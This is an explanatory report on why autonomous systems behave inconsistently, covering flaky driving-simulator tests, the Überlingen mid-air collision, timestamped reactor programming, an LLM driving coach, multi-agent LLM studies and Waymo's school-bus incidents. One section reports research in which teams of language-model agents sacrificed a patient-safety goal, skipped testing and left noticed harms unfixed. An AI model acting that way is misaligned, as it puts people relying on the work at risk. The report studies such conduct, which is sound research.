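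In one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car is supposed to cut in on the test car. In one run, it got ahead of the test car before cutting in, and the two cars crashed, which ended the test. In another run, it was still behind when it moved across, so the cars touched more gently and the test car finished the route.

To find where the variation started, Osikowicz and colleagues recorded what the driving software received and what it commanded at every step, then looked for the first difference between two runs. They found differences in all 220 scenarios, and in 217 the first one appeared within three observations, or 0.15 seconds of simulated time. This suggests that most of the variation comes from how CARLA sets up a scene, which its developers might be able to fix. Despite these differences, 124 scenarios produced the same violations in all ten runs.

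Flakiness was much rarer in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator without pedestrians or cyclists, where 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The roads were easier and the driving software was different, so this is not a fair comparison of the simulators.

### Cutting down a test that fails only sometimes

Engineers often use *delta debugging* to look for the cause of a failure. They remove part of the test, run it again, and keep the shorter version if it still fails, repeating this until they can't remove anything more without losing the failure. This works well if each version of the test either always fails or never fails.

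Suppose instead that a failure appears in 30% of runs. A shortened test that still contains the whole cause will pass a single run 70% of the time, and when it passes, the engineer will wrongly conclude that the removed part mattered. Nine runs would give a 96% chance of seeing the failure at least once, but a long test can have dozens of shortened versions, and each would need nine runs.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) presents three methods that reduce this effort by shortening the failing test. The basic method runs every shortened version repeatedly, groups similar failures and checks statistically whether the original kind of failure still occurs. A faster method removes parts provisionally, repeats the runs only when it needs confirmation, and goes back to an earlier version if the confirmation fails. A third also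 looks for moments when the surroundings are stable, from which a shorter test can start.

Valle and colleagues tried these methods on systems that vary for different reasons. A lift controller made by Orona uses a randomised search to assign lifts, a small wheeled robot varies mainly because of its simulator and the timing of messages between its programs, and a robot arm turns random noise into movements, as a diffusion policy does. Shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. They attribute this to removing parts of the test that add variation but are unrelated to the failure. For example, if a lift fails after a full day of simulated passengers, a test that starts just before the failure gives two runs much less time to diverge.

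### How many runs are enough?

If a failure occurs independently in a share p of runs, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, we need:

`1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)`

For p = 0.05, this is 2.996/0.0513, or 58.4, so it takes 59 runs.

| Failure rate per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in ten runs |
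|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 29 | 65% |
| 5% | 59 | 40% |
| 1% | 299 | 10% |
| 0.3% | 998 | 3% |

The last row matches the three stray runs in 1,000 that Chance and colleagues saw. The Amini and Osikowicz studies both used ten runs per test, so their counts of flaky tests are minimums. A test that fails one time in twenty would usually have passed all ten runs and looked stable.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. We look for the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

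`(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n`

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After ten, the rule gives an upper limit of 30% (the exact figure is 26%), so a scenario that passes ten times in a row might still fail a quarter of the time.

Comparing two versions of the software takes many more runs. Suppose an update raises the failure rate in one scenario from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, engineers need about 435 runs of each version. At 5.6 minutes a run, testing both versions takes more than three days of computing for a single scenario.

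These calculations assume that conditions stay the same from run to run. Running many simulations at once on one computer saves time but raises the computer's load, which may change the rate being measured. Repeating one scenario also gives no information about other scenarios. As a first check, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run.

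### One road, three simulators

Repeating a test in one simulator does not show what would happen in another. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested one lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. Results can differ between simulators like this even if each simulator gives the same result every time, in which case the result is repeatable but not reproducible. The simulators render the road differently and use different physics. For example, BeamNG models how a car's body bends, while the other two treat it as rigid.

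Sorokin and colleagues' remedy, MultiSim, tests each road in two simulators at once. It starts with random roads, combines and alters the most promising ones, and favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre by a similar amount in both simulators. To check the failures, the researchers ran a selection of them five times in the third simulator and called a failure valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, against 65% for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then compares the results, and 47% for searching in one simulator.

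The averages don't show that the best pair of simulators depends on the driving software. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for one network but only 25% for another. The best pair for the second network was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%. An engineer with a new network doesn't know in advance which pair to choose. A pair with a higher share of valid failures also doesn't always find more of them. For the first network, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair did, along with more invalid ones.

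The filter also removes real but intermittent failures. A failure that occurs in 90% of runs has a 59% chance of appearing in all five, and one that occurs in half of runs has a 3% chance. Simulators can also agree with each other but differ from real driving. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and rigid cars, so they may have the same inaccuracies. If BeamNG's more detailed physics were the most realistic, a failure that appeared only there might be the most important one.

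### Should a simulator always repeat itself?

Chance and colleagues want a fully deterministic simulator, and they mention commercial products whose makers claim to offer one. They also mention rr, a debugging tool that Mozilla's developers used to catch rare failures. It runs all of a program's tasks on one processor core, which makes their order controllable but is slower than running them in parallel. Amini and colleagues argue instead that engineers should investigate varying results, because most of them show plausible driving and may reveal real faults.

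A scenario that gives different results when repeated is a useful warning that the car has little safety margin. If a few centimetres decide whether a simulated car hits a cyclist, they could also decide it on a real road, where conditions vary. An engineer who ran a deterministic simulator once would not discover this. However, the failure rate is hard to interpret. A crash in 30% of CARLA runs reflects how that computer scheduled its tasks and how that version of the simulator set up the scene, and neither is related to how often real drivers brake late or real roads are wet.

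Osikowicz and colleagues separate intentional variation, such as background drivers who choose their actions at random, from unintentional variation caused by bugs or the game engine. Intentional variation can come from a recorded seed. It seems better to have a simulator that repeats exactly for a given seed, and to use many seeds to vary the starting positions, the weather and the other drivers' reactions over realistic ranges. Engineers could then measure the failure rate over a known range of conditions and replay any failure. With today's CARLA, they can approximate this by deliberately varying the scenes and running each one several times.

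### Reproducing a simulated crash

Suppose a virtual car hits a cyclist during an overnight test in CARLA. An investigator who has the scenario, the seeds and the software versions may still be unable to reproduce the crash. If it occurs in 1% of runs, ten attempts have only about a 10% chance of showing it. The investigator would also need the hardware, the time step and the load on the computer at the time, because all three can affect the result.

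A full recording is more useful than a rerun. The recorded positions show what happened, and the stored sensor data let the investigator check the driving network step by step. The investigator can also compare the recording with a run that passed. The variation began in the simulator if the car's input differed first, and in the driving software if the car responded differently to identical input. Either way, the driving software may have a fault, since a safe driver should cope with both versions of the scene.

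Simulation is weaker evidence about a crash on a real road. It can show that a car with this software could have crashed in roughly that way, and how often it does so when the starting conditions vary within stated limits. A run without a failure proves little, because the lane-keeping network that passed in the Udacity simulator would have failed on the same road in BeamNG.

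## Aircraft and cars whose parts disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at 34,890 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. Neither aircraft used a learned component. Germany's federal air accident investigators, the BFU, found no technical defect on either aircraft that could have contributed (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). The Boeing's crew followed its collision-avoidance computer and the Tupolev's crew followed the air traffic controller, so both aircraft descended.

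*Disagreement* occurs when two components that should share a view of the world, or a plan, have different ones. It can happen even if each component does the same thing every time when tested alone.

### How two aircraft agree

Both aircraft carried TCAS II, a rule-based predecessor of ACAS Xu. It obtains the altitude of nearby aircraft by radio, tracks their distance and bearing, and estimates the time until they are closest. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, TCAS II at high altitude warns the crew of traffic 48 seconds before the estimated closest point. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, normally an instruction to climb or descend.

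The advisories help only if the two aircraft go opposite ways. When one unit picks a direction, it sends the other a message ruling that direction out. But both units might pick "climb" before either message arrives. Recalculating would not help, because both run the same logic on nearly the same data. TCAS II therefore compares the unique addresses of the two aircraft's transponders, and the unit with the higher address reverses its choice. The Tupolev's address was 154F38 in hexadecimal and the Boeing's was 894012, so the Boeing's unit would have reversed if both had picked the same direction.

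At Überlingen, both aircraft were flying at a nominal 36,000 feet, but the Boeing appeared 25 or 50 feet lower than the Tupolev. To keep the flight paths from crossing, their collision-avoidance units advised the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The best height measurements the BFU had were 36,005 feet for the Boeing and 36,040 for the Tupolev, and each aircraft reported its altitude with an accuracy of only 25 feet either way. Different measurement errors could therefore have swapped the advisories. The Tupolev's crew would then have heard "descend" from both the computer and the controller, and the aircraft would probably have missed each other.

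### The last 43 seconds

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend, which takes almost eight seconds |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot pushes the control column forward |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
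| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent by radio; the controller, busy at another desk, does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller "is guiding us down". Their operations manual supported both positions. It prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described the controller's instructions and looking out of the window as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The BFU found that the international rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory. The crews had no rule for a conflict between a computer and a controller that was as clear as the fixed rule the computers used to settle conflicts with each other.

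TCAS II could reverse an advisory if the situation changed, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate with less than 100 feet between them, so neither unit reversed its advisory. Developers later changed the reversal logic in version 7.1, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) tested.

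The controller was also relying on outdated radar data. The radar display refreshed every 12 seconds, and the image from 21:35:12 showed the Boeing only 100 feet below its assigned level, which was within tolerance. Its descent became visible at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision.

### Same messages, different order

Much shorter delays can make correct programs disagree. Lohstroh, Lee and colleagues use the example of an aircraft door. During flight the door is "armed", so opening it inflates the emergency slide. At the gate, the crew disarms the door and then opens it.

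Suppose that software at an aircraft door handles messages in the order they arrive. The cockpit sends "disarm" at 0 milliseconds, but the message passes through a computer that checks it and reaches the door at 30 milliseconds. The cockpit sends "open" directly at 10 milliseconds, and it arrives at 20. The door opens while still armed, so the slide inflates. If the checking computer were less busy, "disarm" might arrive at 15 milliseconds, before "open", and the slide would stay packed.

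A cockpit display that received the same two messages in the order they were sent would show a disarmed door and a stowed slide. The display and door programs would both be working as written, but they would be in different states. An engineer who tested the door on a lightly loaded computer might never see the fault.

### Waiting or acting on old information

In 2023 Lee and colleagues published a limit on how far any distributed physical system can avoid such problems. For two components, it can be written as:

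`unavailability ≥ latency − inconsistency`

*Latency* is the time it takes for information about an event at one component to reach the other, including computing time and clock error. *Inconsistency* is how far the second component's view is allowed to lag behind. *Unavailability* is how long the second component must wait before it responds to an input of its own, which cannot be negative. A component with several connections must wait as long as the worst one requires.

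Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second. Its brake controller receives commands from the driver's pedal and from a camera computer, whose results arrive 60 milliseconds after each image.

| Permitted lag in the camera's information | Wait after the driver presses the pedal | Distance covered while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 60 ms | 1.5 m |
| 40 ms | 20 ms | 0.5 m |
| 60 ms | 0 ms | 0 m |

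A designer would presumably let the brakes respond to the pedal at once and accept older camera information. For the aircraft door, it makes sense to wait for current information, since opening a fraction of a second later is acceptable. If the network fails, latency has no upper limit, and a component must either wait indefinitely or act on the information it has. Database engineers have long known this special case as the CAP theorem.

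The formula also shows why a collision-avoidance system cannot wait for everyone to agree. TCAS recalculates every second, according to FAA slides, whereas waiting for the controller's radar image to update could have taken 12 of the 35 seconds available.

### Reactors and what they cost

Lohstroh, Lee and colleagues propose the *reactor model* as a remedy, which programmers can use through the open-source framework Lingua Franca. Every message carries a time stamp, and each component handles messages in time-stamp order, whatever order they arrive in. If several messages have the same stamp, the structure of the program determines a fixed order.

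In the door example, "disarm" is stamped 0 and "open" is stamped 10. Suppose engineers have established that no message takes longer than 30 milliseconds. The door receives "open" at 20 milliseconds but waits until 40 to act on it, because by then any message stamped 10 or earlier must have arrived. "Disarm" arrives at 30, so the door handles it first. The wait delays the response to "open" by 20 milliseconds, even when "disarm" arrives early.

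Programmers can shorten the wait by adding a *logical delay* to a connection, which gives its messages later stamps. This delay is the permitted inconsistency in the formula. In the brake example, a logical delay of 40 milliseconds on the camera's messages would cut the wait from 60 milliseconds to 20.

The guarantee holds only if the clocks are synchronised and messages arrive within the 30-millisecond limit. If "disarm" takes 50 milliseconds, the door will already have opened. The program can detect from the time stamp that the message came too late and run a fallback that engineers have prepared, but it can't undo the slide's deployment. A longer limit makes this failure rarer but slows every opening. Time stamps also don't ensure that correctly ordered messages are true, so a robotaxi can still receive a wrong answer from a remote worker, and a chain of agents can still pass along a false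 value.

### A language model as driving coach

Choosing the limit is harder when one component is a language model, because its response time varies. In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) built a simulated car in which a model advises a learner driver and can brake if necessary. They wrote it in Lingua Franca as four reactors.

| Component | What it does | What can vary between runs |
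|---|---|---|
| Coach | A language model classifies the situation and writes one sentence of advice; a rule-based planner passes on the advice or brakes | The model's answer and how long it takes |
| Driver | Follows a script, updated every 100 ms, with a response delay of 500 ms | Nothing; no real person took part |
| Car | Calculates speed from acceleration | Nothing |
| Environment | Calculates distance from speed | Nothing |

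The language model is the only learned component. Prahlad and colleagues used Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, at temperature 0. The model receives the car's distance, speed and steering and the direction of the driver's head ten times a second. It answers with NONE, WARNING or ACTUATE, followed by its advice. The planner issues at most one instruction a second to avoid overwhelming the driver.

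They describe the whole system's behaviour y at time t as:

`y(t) = F(x, driver(t), car(t), coach(t))`

Here x is the starting state and the other terms are inputs. The coach's input includes both what the model wrote and when the answer arrived. With the same inputs, the system always behaved the same way, including its missed deadlines and its responses to them. This follows Lee's advice to decide what counts as an input before asking whether a system is deterministic. The language model is no more predictable than before, so the car may still behave differently if the model answers differently or later on another run.

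Prahlad and colleagues set each model's deadline at its slowest response in 300 runs, which was 186 milliseconds for the smallest model, 250 for the middle one and 613 for the largest. If the model misses its deadline, the program switches to a fixed fallback such as emergency braking. Some answers were still late because the rest of the program slowed the model down and rapidly changing situations took longer to process. Even without those effects, 300 runs within a limit show only that the rate of late answers is probably below 1%. At ten answers a second, a 1% rate would mean one late answer every ten seconds on average.

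The tests covered stopping at a sign 100 metres ahead, slowing from 18 to 11 metres per second, and changing lanes. With the smallest model, the car drove past the stop sign, and Prahlad and colleagues judged that model's accuracy "dangerously low". The two larger models brought the car to a stop. The largest needed fewer instructions and interventions, and let the driver stop closer to the sign. But at 18 metres per second, the car travels 11 metres in the 613 milliseconds the largest model takes, compared with 4.5 metres in the 250 milliseconds the middle model takes. Prahlad and colleagues show representative runs but give no failure rates, so the tests don't establish how often each model would succeed.

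The stop-sign task may also not need a language model at all. The prompt lists the rules, such as answering ACTUATE if the distance is at most 25 metres and the speed is above 2.5 metres per second. A few lines of ordinary code could make these comparisons without error in far less than a millisecond. A language model would be more useful in situations that nobody has reduced to rules, but the right answer is also harder to determine in those situations.

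### Do more agents cancel one another's errors?

If one agent is unreliable, an engineer might use three and take a majority vote. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in `3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³`, or 2.8%, of cases. If all three always make the same errors, the vote is wrong 10% of the time and the extra agents add nothing. In an intermediate case, a shared cause misleads all three 5% of the time, and otherwise each errs independently with a probability of 5%. The vote is then wrong about 5.7% of the time, mostly because of the shared cause.

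Copies of one model probably share many causes of error. In a route-choice experiment described in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led AI agents to keep avoiding the emptier road. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per journey, but no agent did. People's habits varied more, which may have spread them across the roads.

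Giving agents different inputs can help them coordinate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents at a time chose between services with limited capacity. In some groups all nine agents received the same random number, and in others each agent received a different one. In two of the models tested, the agents picked each service at nearly the same overall rate either way, but groups with different numbers wasted less capacity. Identical deterministic agents with identical inputs all make the same choice, which is why two TCAS units need different addresses. Making each agent perfectly repeatable could therefore make the group perform worse.

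Discussion does not reliably fix this either. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams tended to average the views of experts and non-experts, and that failing to identify the expert was not the main problem. Larger teams averaged more, but averaging also made teams harder for a hostile member to mislead.

### Teams that check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, they had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, since catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445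 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone, or in a team on one task, was evidently a poor guide to how it behaved in a team on another task.

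Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix a harm they had noticed. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and another Claude model labelled the behaviour after being told how each run had ended. The link was weaker in the news task.

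Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably solved the problem. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents working for different people who shared a resource. Its 77 scenarios covered four simulated settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes. A single coordinator serving everyone generally did better than a team with one agent per person. In the computing budget setting with Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team whose members could exchange messages.

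The door problem also appears in the group orders. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of the completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but the message had entered its working context before it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran scenarios that had failed, this time blocking the final order until the agent had read all its waiting messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns. They honoured it in 46% of reruns without the block, so nearly half of the failures disappeared when the same scenario was run again unchanged. Allowing only a lead agent to place the final order achieved just 47%. The block works like a reactor's wait, although it covers only messages that have already been delivered.

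Teams sometimes did better with less communication. In the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and 70% with them.

The finding about unread messages probably applies best to machines, because any component can act before it has processed a message, with results such as a wrong food order or an inflated slide. The percentages should not be applied to machines, because they vary widely between models and tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and none of the tasks involved moving machinery or millisecond deadlines. A brake controller has a fixed job and can't leave safety to another component. Diffusion of responsibility is a more realistic concern where several language-model agents plan or supervise the work of machines, for example in a warehouse.

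### Who knew what, and when

After Überlingen, investigators had to work out when each participant could have known that the Boeing was descending.

| Who or what | When the information was available | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's crew | Advisory to descend at 21:34:56 | Boeing's voice recorder |
| Tupolev's TCAS computer | Stored the Boeing's advisory at 21:34:56 | The computer's memory chip |
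| Tupolev's crew | The navigator said "It is going to pass beneath us!" at about 21:35:13 | Tupolev's voice recorder |
| Controller | Radio report at 21:35:19, radar image at 21:35:24; noticed neither | Recordings on the ground |

The Tupolev's computer held the Boeing's advisory while the Tupolev's crew was still discussing whether to climb or descend, but TCAS doesn't show a crew what it has advised the other aircraft. A log therefore has to record what appeared on each display and what each component used, as well as the data inside the machine. The BFU could not determine what range the Boeing's traffic display was set to, so it could not tell whether the Boeing's crew could have seen the Tupolev before the first warning.

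A useful log records when the sender created each message, when it arrived and when the receiver acted on it. In the group orders, the first two times would have suggested that the ordering agent knew about the request, and only the third would have shown that it didn't. The log should also include the sender and a sequence number for each message, so that an investigator can spot missing messages.

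These times are useful only if the clocks agree. The TCAS computers recorded elapsed time, which the BFU had to convert to UTC, and they stored data only every two seconds. Within the same second, the controller's instruction ended, the advisories began and the Tupolev's pilot pushed the control column forward. Establishing the order of such events requires finer time stamps and a record of how far each clock was off.

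Keeping copies of data in more than one place helps. Impact and fire destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's had stored some of the Boeing's data, including altitudes and the advisory to descend. The Boeing's unit never sent the Tupolev its later advisory to descend faster, so investigators knew of that one only from the voice recorder.

A log for the driving coach would need to record each prompt, each answer and when the answer arrived. At ten short answers a second, that is 36,000 answers an hour. The log would also need to record every missed deadline and which rule took over. Otherwise, an investigator could not tell whether the car braked because the model returned ACTUATE or because its answer arrived too late.

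## Robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have made the same visible mistake on public roads for more than one reason. From September 2025, its driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A stopped school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and every US state requires drivers to stop for it, at least on ordinary two-lane roads. The cars did not fail every time, so their behavior can easily look random. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the company's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly".

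### An update that changed what an old feature did

Waymo gave its explanation in December 2025 in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but none had to visit a garage because the remedy was new software.

Driving software predicts what nearby vehicles will do and plans its own movement accordingly. Waymo's software had long included a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and deployed it widely in mid-September. With this version, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the school bus it had stopped for, so the car drove on to clear the way. According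 to Waymo, this behaviour first appeared with the August release.

Such a fault can be intermittent even when the software makes no random draws, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the feature moves the car whenever the software estimates a chance above 50% that a bus is trying to pull away. For stopped school buses, the old method's estimates ranged from 5% to 30%, depending on the angle, the road and the traffic, so the feature never moved the car. The new method's estimates range from 5% to 60%, so the car now drives on from a few buses and waits for the rest. It would do the same again in an identical scene. Engineers who tested the feature alone would have found nothing wrong, because its code had not changed.

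This is a case of *drift*, a change over time in the data, the sensors or the software, after which earlier test results no longer apply. Sensors usually drift gradually, but a software update can change thousands of cars within days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then drives on, the first event that Waymo later traced to the fault |
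| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations that the company ties to the fault |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rising rate of passed buses and find the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected vehicles in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

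With the fix, the software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo made other improvements around school buses in the same release. It reported no collisions related to the fault.

When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October, it noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week. At that rate, they drove only about 14 million miles in the seven weeks from mid-September to the start of the fix. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this undermines safety claims based on total mileage, because most of those miles were driven on other software. Miles driven on older software are still good evidence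 about whatever an update doesn't change. But outsiders can't tell what that is, and in this case Waymo itself found the side effect only after the cars were on the road.

### Before and after the fix

Most of the known incidents come from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, and the district's lawyers concluded that the updates were not working as intended. However, Waymo was still rolling out the fix until 17 November, so two of its cars at the same bus stop could have been running different software.

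Four days after the letter, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether it had stopped operating at school times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed a recall, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company refused to suspend service.

An incident on 1 December is harder to attribute to the staged rollout, which had ended two weeks earlier. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district's police chief as saying that the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car went past. On 19 December, according to Blad, another car moved through an opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus.

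Waymo had meanwhile tested two cars with seven of the district's buses, from different manufacturers, in a four-hour session. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, as saying that two or three more violations followed. A session like this can reveal a fault that affects every bus of one make, but it would probably miss a rare fault. If each car passed a bus every two minutes, there would be 240 passes, giving a 21% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 passes.

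By mid-January, the district's count had reached 24, five more than on 20 November. Excluding the Thanksgiving and winter holidays, that period covered roughly five school weeks, in which the old rate would have produced seven or eight. A difference this small could easily be chance, so these counts don't show whether the fix helped. Waymo was also expanding its service area in Austin around then, so its cars may have encountered more buses.

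Koopman doubts that Waymo's explanation covers even all the incidents before the fix. The recall describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then drove on, but Koopman writes that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. Hafezizadeh also said that some did not stop at all. The fault that Waymo described arises only while a car is yielding to the bus, so it can't explain the cars that never yielded.

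The incident that led to NHTSA's investigation, in Atlanta on 22 September, may have had yet another cause. Waymo said the car approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible (quoted from Reuters in Slashdot's *US Investigates Waymo Robotaxis Over Safety Around School Buses*). According to NHTSA, the car came from a side street on the bus's right, stopped, drove around the front of the bus and then continued along its left side, past the extended stop arm. The angle might explain why the car started around the bus, but it hardly explains why the car continued past the stop arm.

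The problem may also have begun before September. Blad reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of them happened before the summer holidays, the August release can't have caused those.

### A question for a worker in Michigan

The known events of the 12 January 2026 incident are different. The car did stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls.

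At about 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather, an Austin school bus was picking up children on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car asked *remote assistance*, a service in which people elsewhere give driverless cars information or advice, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and none of the vehicles hit anyone.

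The November fix probably could not have prevented this, because it keeps the car stopped for a school bus with active signals, and the software had just received the answer that the signals were not active. Even with the first fault completely repaired, a Waymo car could still stop for a bus and then drive past it.

Remote assistance adds more variation. Whether the car requests help presumably depends on how uncertain its software is, which can change with the light or the angle. Two workers may answer differently about the same images, and one worker may answer differently at the end of a shift. The images may also arrive late or in poor quality. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a worker who looks briefly at a choppy video could miss them. The NTSB has not established why the worker answered "No", but the four cars that had already driven past may have made the scene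 look like ordinary traffic.

The worker's answer is an input to the car's software, like a camera image. The software may have been deterministic given the images and the answer "No", but a roadside observer who could not see the message would have seen the car change its behavior for no apparent reason.

The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another incident on 25 March. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

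### Better than human drivers?

Waymo argues that it should keep operating because its cars are safer than human drivers. Peña said that the school bus incidents had involved no collisions and that the company was confident of doing better around school buses than human drivers, who illegally pass stopped buses an estimated 42 million times a year. Waymo also told a local station that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, an assistant chief of the district's police replied that children are less safe when a Waymo car illegally passes a district bus.

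The pedestrian figure is an average over all kinds of driving, so it could be correct even if the cars handle school buses badly. Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, and offers a rough comparison for school buses. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or about 12 for every 100 cars. The district had recorded about 7,000 violations in an area of about 700,000 residents, which Koopman calculates as about 1 for every 100 residents.

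This probably exaggerates the difference, because each robotaxi drives more than a private car. A fleet of 2,000 to 3,000 vehicles driving two million miles a week averages roughly 650 to 1,000 miles per vehicle, while a private car driven 12,000 miles a year averages about 230 miles a week. Adjusting for mileage would reduce Waymo's rate to three or four times the human rate. But the 24 violations accumulated in about half a school year, while the 7,000 may cover a full one, and adjusting for that would raise Waymo's relative rate. Checking either Koopman's estimate or Waymo's claim would require knowing how many stopped buses each kind of driver met.

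According to the Austin school district's police, about 98% of human drivers ticketed for passing a stopped school bus in the first half of the school year did not receive a second ticket. Koopman takes this as a sign that people learn faster than Waymo's cars. Because Waymo's cars share software, the comparison counts a second offence by a different car as a repeat, which is a little unfair. But the shared software is also why one bad update could affect 3,067 vehicles.

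The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads for over eight hours a day, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon. If Waymo's pedestrian figures are right, having human drivers make those trips instead would also put pedestrians at risk. Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as avoiding bus stops at the published times or putting safety drivers in the cars near school buses. These seem hard for Waymo to argue against, since it did not yet know why its cars were still passing buses.

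### The recall query of November 2026

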